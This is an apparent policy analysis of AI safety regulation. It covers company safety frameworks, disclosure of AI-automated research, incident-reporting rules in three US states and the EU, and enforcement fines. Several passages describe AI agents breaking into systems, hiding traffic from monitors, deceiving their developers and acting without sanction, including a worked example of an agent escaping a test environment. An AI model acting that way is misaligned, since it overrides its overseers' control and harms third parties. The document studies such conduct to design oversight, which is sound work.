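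These scores measure what the documents promise. They are a poor guide to how safely the companies behave, because a careful company that writes little will score badly and a careless one could score well by making promises it does not keep. The criteria also test whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. The ranking depends on such choices about what to measure. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

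The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural because the industry has had only a few years to develop practices that others built up over decades. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a framework is mostly useless. The gap between a framework's score and the peer ceiling is more telling, because every practice counted in the ceiling already appears in some company's framework.

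The figures also don't measure what SB 53 has achieved, because the study assessed frameworks from before the law took effect. Companies have since revised some of them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the study scored with a new version. It had also published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 came into force, but the researchers scored the older voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive. If other companies also keep a compliance framework separate from their voluntary policy, the legally binding document may be narrower than the one they present to the public as their safety policy.

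Publication has still been useful, because without it nobody outside the companies could have compared their promises or noticed that xAI had dropped its thresholds. A government can use the frameworks to see which risks a company says it takes seriously and roughly how it intends to respond, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the company would stop a release.

### The proposal on AI-driven development

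The documents described so far concern the dangers of particular models and how a company manages them. They reveal little about how far a developer has automated its own research. That could matter a great deal, because AI systems that do much of the work of building their successors might speed up progress in every dangerous field at once. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research and development, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*

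In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, Defense One). The group had already set out a detailed disclosure scheme in its August blueprint. At the time of the October proposal, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

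The blueprint starts from the fact that the best evidence on automating research is inside the companies, which have commercial reasons to keep it private. California's rules would require them to disclose only some of it. Large developers must summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the statute does not treat faster research as a catastrophic risk in itself. A company could therefore hand half its research to AI systems without having to tell the state.

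The blueprint would cover any developer that had trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The developer would file a confidential report with the federal government every quarter. If automation increased materially between reports, it would have four business days from discovering the change to file an update. These reporting rules are based on US securities law, under which public companies file quarterly accounts and report major events separately.

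Each report would be based mainly on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to autonomous work in each category of research. The company's own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, would only supplement these figures. The report would also cover human oversight, including the share of the AI's work that people review.

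Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's code in a week and its engineers review 500 of them, a review rate of 5%. If the agents' output doubles and the engineers still review 500, the rate falls to 2.5%, although no one has decided to weaken oversight. Quarterly figures would show that decline. Under the blueprint, the company would also report whether staff have enough time and information to judge the work and can intervene before the work is used, since a high review rate means little if reviewers approve everything in seconds.

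The public would get summaries of only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, and periodic government reports that combine the companies' data. Developers could face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Penalizing truthful disclosures would give developers a reason not to measure trends that might get them into trouble.

Measurement is the hardest part of the scheme, and the blueprint largely leaves it to later regulations. If an engineer starts an agent in the morning and checks its work in the evening, the regulator would have to decide whether that counts as autonomous. Computing power could also be a misleading measure. An AI system might use very little of it to choose a company's next experiments, an important part of research, while a routine experiment designed by a human could use thousands of times more.

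## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast?

The legal definition of a reportable incident largely determines what the government learns. California, New York and Illinois share one definition, and the EU has another. Both mainly cover incidents that have already caused harm.

### What the three states count

SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

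- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of them, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"; and
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

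Under the clause on weights, a developer must report an incident only if at least one person has been injured. Until then, it doesn't have to report even that a hostile government has copied a model that can help design a pathogen. If the thief later uses the copy to hurt someone, the developer may never find out that its model was involved. The injury condition was added to the bill late, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

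The clause on catastrophic harm uses the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, so it can apply when nobody is hurt if property damage exceeds $1 billion. It is not entirely clear whether the clause also covers smaller harm from a danger that could have become catastrophic, but the word "materialization" suggests that the catastrophe itself has to occur.

The statute does not define loss of control, so it is unclear whether an agent that ignores an order to stop would qualify. The developer would have to report it as a loss of control only if someone got hurt.

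The deception clause is the only one that requires no harm, but the model must deceive its own developer, not just a user or another company. The statute does not explain how to measure a "materially increased" risk.

These clauses leave out some serious events. Suppose a man follows a chatbot's instructions and poisons one person. The developer would not have to report this in California, because nobody stole the model's weights, the developer did not lose control of the model, the model did not deceive the developer, and the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold.

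New York's amended RAISE Act and the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly repeat the four clauses almost word for word, so all three states have the same gaps.

### What the EU counts

Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
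- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition sets no minimum number of victims, so the poisoning could be reportable there. An infringement of fundamental rights can count without death, injury or physical damage. The other outcomes all involve actual harm or disruption, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the definition does not include near misses.

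Developers may struggle to apply parts of the definition. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that, to use the fundamental-rights clause, a company would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in its own data. The paper adds that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious" harm to health. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the definition excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

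Who receives an incident report depends on the product. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk reports to the AI Office under Article 55. Companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, report to national authorities under Article 73. *A pragmatic classification framework* points out that no EU body has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports.

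The Code of Practice appears to extend the list for models with systemic risk. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. The Act's definition does not mention such breaches, and the code provides that the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach with none of the four listed outcomes is not a serious incident. The stronger reading is that it should report the breach, because the code sets a separate deadline for breaches and requires signatories to interpret its terms in light of the aim of managing systemic risk.

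### When the deadlines start and end

| Regime | What starts the deadline | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, to Cal OES | Optional amended report |
| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours, to the office in the Department of Financial Services | Optional amended report |
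| Illinois | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours, to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Optional amended report |
| All three states, if danger is imminent | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Optional amended report |
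| EU Code of Practice | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, but the law does not explain what "discovering" means. An engineer might see strange log entries on Monday, and the company's lawyers might conclude on Friday that they amount to a critical safety incident. If discovery means the lawyers' conclusion, a slow internal review postpones the deadline.

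Illinois largely avoids this problem, because its 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief. New York uses the same test but adds the developer's own determination as an alternative starting point. New York's law does not specify which applies if the two fall on different days. The earlier date makes more sense, since otherwise a developer could gain time by delaying its determination.

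The 24-hour rule applies only when the imminent risk comes from an event that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If a criminal group stole a model's weights and threatened to use them in an attack the next day, the developer could call the police, but it would probably have no duty under this rule to warn anyone, because the theft had not yet injured anybody.

The AI Act tells model providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days for them. The code fills that gap for its signatories, save in exceptional circumstances:

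- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death; and
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

The periods of two, ten and 15 days match those in Article 73 for high-risk systems, as Sidhu and colleagues describe them. The code adds the five-day category. It allows more time to report a death than a breach, perhaps because an intrusion or a power cut can spread while the company investigates, and establishing that a model contributed to a death may take longer. The deadlines also apply if a provider only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

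### What goes in the report

The states require little detail in an incident report. The developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it must be reported and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also record whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to identify the cause, list the victims or explain what it will do next. If it learns more after filing, it "may" send an amended report but does not have to, so an agency could be left with an account the developer knows is incomplete.

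Under the European Commission's code, the first report covers:

- the start and end dates;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model, and the available material on its part in the incident;
- the provider's response; and
- anything the provider recommends that the authorities do.

If a provider does not yet know something, it notes this in the report. The final report must also analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It should mention related patterns from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The 60-day period for the final report starts when the provider resolves the incident, so a difficult case could stay open for a long time, with an update every four weeks.

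### Fast or accurate?

A fast report is valuable if someone can act on it. An agency that hears of an attack while it is under way can warn other targets or help contain it. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. An attack that fast could end before anyone had to report it, even under a 72-hour deadline.

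Early reports are often wrong. After three days, a developer may not know which model was responsible, whether the agent copied any data or whether an outsider was controlling it. The people who could answer those questions are also trying to stop the damage. A hurried company may identify the wrong cause, or let its lawyers write a report too cautious to be useful to the agency.

California's 15-day deadline should produce better first reports, but they may arrive too late for an emergency response. The state's 24-hour rule does not cover an attack that threatens only data or property. New York and Illinois will hear about incidents sooner but may never learn the cause, because they do not require a second report. The code addresses both problems by requiring an early warning and a later explanation. This seems the better design, although it means more paperwork for the developer and gives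 the AI Office several reports to read on each incident.

### A worked example

Suppose a large developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model exceeds the American and European computation thresholds, and the developer operates in all three states and has signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code. A configuration error has left the test environment connected to the internet. An agent built on the model enters an unrelated company's server and copies some files. It harms nobody, and the server keeps running. An engineer sees the intrusion in the logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, when all three state laws will be in force.

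Three of the four clauses in the state laws clearly do not apply. The developer may well have lost control of the agent, but this injured nobody. The agent did not steal a frontier model's weights, and even if the copied files had contained some, copying them would have injured nobody. The harm is also far from catastrophic.

That leaves deception, which raises three questions:

1. **Did the agent deceive its developer?** Using an open internet connection is not deceptive. Hiding its traffic from the developer's monitors probably is. If it used a stolen password to enter the server, it deceived the other company and not the developer.
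2. **Does the exception for tests apply?** It covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". The developer designed this one to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exception probably does not apply. But the developer could argue that avoiding detection is an ordinary part of hacking.
3. **Did the event show materially increased catastrophic risk?** An agent that escapes a test and breaks into a real company might do far worse next time. On the other hand, it did no damage, and the developer may already have known that the model could hack. The statutes offer no way to settle this, and the developer makes the first judgement itself.

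A real breach in 2026 raised the same problem. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the state laws, but Mission Local reported that a Cal OES official told a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

The deadlines below assume that the deception clause applies and that Monday's logs already show the deception. The EU row does not depend on deception.

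| Regime | Is a report due? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the deception clause applies | Tuesday 16 February |
| New York | Only if the deception clause applies | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | Only if the deception clause applies | Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. |
| 24-hour rule in all three states | No, because nobody is in imminent danger | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 February |

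If the engineer does not find the hidden traffic until 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the deadlines in New York and Illinois move to 9 a.m. on Saturday, and California's moves to 18 February. The European deadline stays the same, because the developer already knew on Monday that its model was involved.

The answer is also uncertain under the EU rules. The code does not define a "serious" breach, and a developer might consider a few copied files minor. If the files contain personal data, the breach may also infringe fundamental-rights obligations, which would have to be reported within 15 days. The developer could also argue that it owed no report because the AI Act may not cover unreleased models. But the code's signatories promise to report incidents throughout a model's life, including its development.

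A small change in the facts would remove most of the doubt in the US. If the intrusion disabled a hospital computer and one patient was injured, the developer would have to report a loss of control in all three states. If other patients were still in danger, it would also have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

### Data-breach and securities rules

Other laws may require disclosure of the same event. In the worked example, state data breach laws would apply mainly to the company whose server the agent entered. If the files contained protected information, that company would have to notify the people affected and, in some states, regulators.

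If the breached company is public, the securities rule's deadline of four business days may apply too. Merken and Scarcella explain that the disclosure covers the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations. If the company decides on Wednesday 3 February that the intrusion is material to investors, it must disclose it by Tuesday 9 February. Investors could then learn of the breach a week before the AI developer's deadline for reporting it to California.

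These rules are a poor substitute for AI incident reports, because the breached company may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone which model the agent used or why that model's safeguards failed.

A developer covered by all three states' laws will have to report separately to each state, because fulfilling one law's duty does not satisfy another's. The RAISE Act, for instance, expressly adds its duties to those under other laws. All three states allow an agency to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, though New York would still require a copy of each report. However, no federal law imposes a comparable duty.

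### Should developers have to report near misses?

The worked example is close to what the EU code calls a near miss, because it could have become a serious incident but did no real harm. Neither the code nor the state laws require developers to report every near miss. The code covers near misses only where they appear connected to a serious incident, and the state laws cover only those that meet the deception clause.

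New York nearly adopted a wider rule. Before it was amended, the RAISE Act required developers to report any event that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. According to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, such events included autonomous behaviour by a model, the release of its weights and the failure of its safeguards. Under that rule, the developer in the worked example would very probably have had to report, whether or not the agent had deceived anyone. A bill in Congress would also require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

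The main argument for a wider rule is that a warning is most useful while there is still time to act. Gomez and colleagues propose requiring developers to report before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its eventual effects. The theft of a dangerous model's weights meets all three conditions. The developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next, so under a law that required reports only after an injury, reporting would depend on information the developer may never have.

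Other fields already work this way. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. International aviation rules require investigations of near misses and separate them from the question of blame. Sidhu and colleagues observe that AI has no widely used equivalent. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

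One objection to a wide rule is that the regulator could receive more reports than it can handle. Near misses are not rare in testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. Suppose that ten developers each report 500 suspicious events a month, and that one event in 1,000 reveals a serious flaw. The regulator would receive 5,000 reports a month, of which five would reveal a serious flaw. At an hour per report, it would need about 30 full-time staff just to read them.

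A broad reporting rule could also punish the developers that monitor their systems most closely. Imagine that two companies run identical agents, and each company's agents cause 40 near misses a month. One company reviews everything its agents do and finds all 40, while the other reviews 5% and finds two. The second company would appear 20 times safer. It would also have less legal exposure, because a reporting deadline cannot start for an event that nobody discovers. This problem is worse for near misses than for actual harm, which victims, doctors or the police may notice even if the developer does not.

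The code reduces that advantage by requiring signatories to look for serious incidents. They must check sources such as media reports and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to report problems to them. They also agree to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because it may otherwise be lost. But outside sources will rarely reveal a near miss inside a laboratory.

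A shorter list of reportable near misses would address much of the concern about the volume of reports. Gomez and colleagues suggest immediate reports when weights are stolen, when the developer loses control of a model, and when a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Theft of weights is the easiest to put into law, because it should be rare and a developer can usually recognise it. The other two need careful definitions. For example, many people ask chatbots about poisons, and most of the answers don't help anyone make a weapon.

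The researchers tested their proposal on ten cases, most of them real. Under its criteria, five needed international escalation, two deserved an alert, and three were discarded. One alert concerned a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database. The exposure did little harm but could have had severe consequences, and a rule based on actual harm would miss such cases. However, the discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves labelled a near miss. Ten cases chosen by the proposal's designers are not enough to show how many false alarms it would produce in daily use. The researchers also tested only their own criteria, so their criticism of SB 53 and the AI Act rests on reading those laws, not on testing how they perform.

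For less serious near misses, regular totals would probably work better than individual reports. Developers could state how many they found and what share of their agents' activity they reviewed, so that a thorough company would not look worse than a careless one. Large developers could include these figures in their quarterly summaries to the states, but the laws do not require it.

Reporting totals would also help with harms that are individually small. The laws treat each incident separately, whereas EU rules require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues give the example of xAI's Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Assessing each image separately misses the scale of the harm.

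Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours makes little sense for such harms, because there is no single incident to report and some users are always affected. Gomez and colleagues would instead require a report when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures on different kinds of psychological harm, which can't be meaningfully compared.

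## What powers and fines back these duties, and are they enough to deter silence?

The EU can demand documents from a developer, inspect its model, take the model off the market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The American states can do much less. Their attorneys general must go to court to win a penalty of at most $1 million or $3 million per violation, and a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Fines that small will deter a developer from keeping quiet only if it loses very little by reporting or if somebody is almost certain to find out.

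### Who enforces the state laws

In California, Cal OES receives the reports but cannot punish anyone. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, by filing a civil suit. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists four grounds for suing a large frontier developer: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

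SB 53 gives neither office a routine way to inspect a company. The Attorney General can subpoena records under general state law, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. That reason would often have to come from an employee or a journalist.

New York gives its regulator more to do. The new office in the Department of Financial Services must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General. Judging by the act's text from the New York State Senate, the office could also make rules requiring developers to file their frameworks with it or send more information after an incident. But it cannot raise the fines, which the statute sets, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

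After a hearing, the New York office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current registration or leaving false information in it. This is the only penalty the office can impose itself, and it comes to $365,000 a year. The act bars such a company from operating a frontier model in the state but provides no specific way to shut it down. A missing registration might also count as a failure to file a required document, in which case the Attorney General could sue for the larger penalty as well.

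Illinois copies most of this. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the state's emergency management agency runs the scheme and can levy the same $1,000 a day, but only the Attorney General can sue for the larger penalties. The law adds failure to have the yearly audit as a fifth ground for a suit. The Attorney General also receives incident reports directly, so does not have to wait for a referral. However, Illinois cannot penalise a company for breaking its framework or skipping an audit until 2028, when those duties start.

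None of the three laws lets a private person sue for these penalties. If an attorney general has other priorities, nobody else can collect them.

### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission can act without going to court first. If a former employee tells the AI Office that a provider has hidden a serious incident, the Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider has complied. The request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

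If the provider's answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July, allows the Commission to ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the machines that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off its logging so that it cannot see which tests the evaluators run. An evaluation could reveal a dangerous ability that a provider had kept to itself, but it is less likely to uncover a past incident, because investigators would need logs and internal messages for that.

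Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses such a request. The article also lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation and EU representatives. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents, so the Commission probably could not use this power to order a missing incident report. It could still demand the same facts under Article 91 or fine the provider for the omission.

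Under Article 101, the Commission imposes the fine itself. It must find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did one of four things:

- broke the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignored a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93; or
- denied the Commission access to a model.

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing to answer, even if it never proves the violation it set out to investigate, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The states have no equivalent power.

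Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can also see the evidence against it and can later challenge the fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The process could easily take years. In urgent cases, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do this, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

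Enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### The maximum fines

The table compares the highest fines with the revenue of a hypothetical developer that takes in $50 billion a year, or about $95,000 a minute.

| Jurisdiction | Highest fine | Time the developer takes to earn it |
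|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | About 10 minutes, then 32 minutes |
| Illinois | Same as New York | Same as New York |
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days ($1.5 billion) |
| Japan (proposed) | ¥100 million, about $628,000 | About 7 minutes |
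| South Korea | 30 million won, about $20,000 | About 13 seconds |

Japan's figure comes from a bill that a government panel outlined on 27 November 2026. The fine would apply to companies that disobey government orders, and individuals could face up to a year in prison (Faisal, *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, 2026). South Korea's figure comes from its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026.

The EU's two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3% of that is €15 million. Below that level the fixed limit applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. The US state laws do not fine small firms. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue even for a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue.

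### How violations add up

The effect of a $1 million cap per violation depends on what counts as one violation, which the state laws do not define. If a company hides an incident for 60 days, a court could count one violation or 60. One is the better reading in New York and Illinois, because their legislatures included "for each day" in the penalty for a missing registration but not in the penalty for a missing report. California's penalty clause does not mention days either.

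One episode can still break several duties. Imagine that in 2028 a developer releases a model without a promised test, falsely claims to have run the test, and later fails to report an incident involving the model. That is at least three violations, so the maximum fine in California is $3 million. In New York and Illinois, it is $7 million each if the court counts the second and third violations as "subsequent", or $3 million each if "subsequent" means after an earlier judgment. The maximum across the three states is therefore $17 million under the first reading and $9 million under the second.

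Penalties for false statements could add up faster. Under California's consumer protection laws, courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court in 2022 upheld $302 million in penalties, at only $1,250 per violation. An attorney general could try the same approach with a developer that repeated a false safety claim in many places. It would not do much to deter silence, because a company that hides one incident has failed to file only one report.

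In the EU, the Commission sets a fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement rather than by multiplying a fixed sum, so a provider can be fined more for staying silent longer. The Commission must also consider any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which usually means a charge for each day until a company complies, but sets no rate for them.

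A provider would also find it hard to avoid a fine by waiting. The Commission has five years to impose one, and if the conduct is continuing, the five years start only when the conduct stops. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years, which court proceedings can extend. If a failure to report counts as continuing conduct, the period does not begin until the provider files the report.

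### How the American fines shrank

The states' first proposals were much tougher. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to what a developer spent on computing power for its model. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. These fines would have grown as training runs became more expensive, whereas a fixed cap loses value through inflation.

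An earlier version of SB 53 set a fixed maximum fine of $10 million, which the legislature cut to $1 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the cut alongside other concessions, including one that limited some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that actually cause harm. Together, these changes leave developers with fewer incidents to report and a lower maximum fine for hiding one.

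New York also reduced its proposed fines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that both chambers passed, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These figures are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the bill's main cost threshold for a frontier model, so they may have come from SB 1047. The amendments that Governor Hochul negotiated cut both maximum fines by 90%.

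They also removed a clause that let the Attorney General seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction could be more useful than a fine against a company that refuses to report, because a court can keep increasing the penalties for defying it. The Attorney General may still be able to get one, since the amended act preserves remedies under existing law. New York's Executive Law allows injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law, but a single missing report might not qualify.

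### When silence pays

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A government can therefore make up for rare detection with heavier fines, which cost less than hiring more inspectors. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended the theory to offenders who can report themselves. Offenders will report if the penalty for doing so is no greater than the punishment they can expect for staying silent, and the authorities save the expense of investigating them.

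The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that has discovered a reportable incident. Let L be what reporting would cost it, for example through lost customers, delayed products and awkward questions from regulators. Let p be the probability that the authorities find out if it stays silent, and F the fine for silence. If they find out, the company suffers the loss L anyway and pays the fine as well:

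cost of reporting = L

expected cost of silence = p × (L + F)

The company reports only if silence would cost at least as much as reporting, so L ≤ p(L + F). Solving for the fine gives:

F ≥ L(1 − p) / p

Suppose a report would cost the company $50 million, and a company that stays silent has a 20% chance of being caught and having to bear that cost plus a fine. To deter silence, the fine must reach $50 million × 0.8 / 0.2 = $200 million. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost of silence is 20% of $51 million, or $10.2 million, so the company saves almost $40 million on average by not reporting.

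The formula can also show how likely detection must be for a given fine to work. The answer is p ≥ L / (L + F), which gives the following results when L is $50 million:

| Fine | Where it applies | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California; first violation in New York and Illinois | 98% |
| $3 million | Later violations in New York and Illinois | 94% |
| $10 million | First violation under New York's 2025 bill | 83% |
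| $30 million | Later violations under New York's 2025 bill | 63% |
| $1.5 billion | EU, for a company with $50 billion in revenue | 3% |

No regulator detects 98% of hidden incidents. At a 20% chance of detection, even the fines in New York's original bill would have deterred silence only about less costly incidents.

The calculation assumes that the company cares only about money, treats a 20% chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $20 million, and knows L, p and F. It also assumes that the state always sues when it discovers a violation, always wins, and always gets the maximum. Finally, it assumes that the loss L is the same whether the company reports the incident or somebody else exposes it.

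The $50 million and the 20% are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to both. At a 20% chance of detection, a $1 million fine is enough if reporting costs less than $250,000. Many reports might cost less than that. The states require only a short statement and exempt incident reports from public records laws, so customers and competitors may never see them. A developer whose model has already injured someone may also assume the story will come out, which raises p and makes silence pointless.

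The fines are least likely to deter silence about incidents inside the laboratory that have not harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving the staff who monitor it. There is no victim to complain, and perhaps only a few employees know. If the chance of detection is 2% and a report would cost the company $50 million, the fine would have to be $2.45 billion to deter silence, which is more than even the EU could impose on the company in the example. These are also the incidents that a government most needs developers to report, because it has few other ways to learn of them.

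Smaller fines can deter silence if regulators are more likely to detect it. The AI Office has opened three channels for tips, as 高 reported: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on a provider's model, and a confidential one for people who work with providers. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations, but New York's act has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If tips raised the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, the fine needed to deter silence in the main example would fall from $200 million to $50 million, which is still 50 times California's cap.

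### What the calculation leaves out

The formula includes only the fine and the loss from disclosure. A company caught hiding an incident may suffer in other ways, and these could matter more than the fine.

Damage to reputation is the most obvious other deterrent. In the main example, California's $1 million fine would be enough to deter silence if exposure as a company that hides dangers cost the developer a further $199 million, or 0.4% of its annual revenue. That is plausible, but research on other industries is mixed. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that American companies that misreported their finances lost over seven times as much through damage to their reputation as through legal penalties. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found no comparable effect for companies that broke environmental laws, whose market value fell by about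 as much as the legal penalties. A likely explanation is that investors and customers punish a company for deceiving them but care less about harm to strangers. Customers might well leave a developer that hid the theft of their data, but they have less reason to leave one that didn't tell Cal OES about a deceptive model in its laboratory.

**Lawsuits** can encourage or discourage reporting. If a model injures someone, the victim may still sue under ordinary injury law. The court can make the developer hand over internal records, and evidence that it hid earlier incidents could lead a jury to award much larger damages. But a frank report might also help a victim sue, so a company's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible.

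Hiding **repeated violations** is riskier than hiding one. Suppose a company hides ten incidents, each with an independent 20% chance of being discovered, and an investigation into any one would expose them all. The chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, and the fine needed to deter silence falls from $200 million to about $6 million per incident. That is still above the American caps, but only twice the cap for later violations in New York and Illinois.

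**An order to stop selling a model** could cost far more than any American fine. If EU sales of one model made up a fifth of the developer's $50 billion annual revenue, a ban would cost it about $27 million in revenue a day, or more than $200 million in just over a week. It would lose less profit than revenue, because it would save some running costs. The Commission would probably reserve such an order for a serious danger rather than a late report. But a provider cannot be sure of that, so the power gives it a strong reason to cooperate once an investigation has begun. The states' reporting laws include no similar power.

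**Personal liability** matters because individuals decide whether a company reports. The American and EU fines fall on the company. An executive whose bonus depends on releasing a model on time may gain from hiding a problem even if the company loses, and will hardly notice a $1 million fine on the company. Japan's proposed prison terms would reach such a person directly, though they would apply only to people who fail to report or who disobey an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The risk of prison might also make employees reluctant to write down their concerns.

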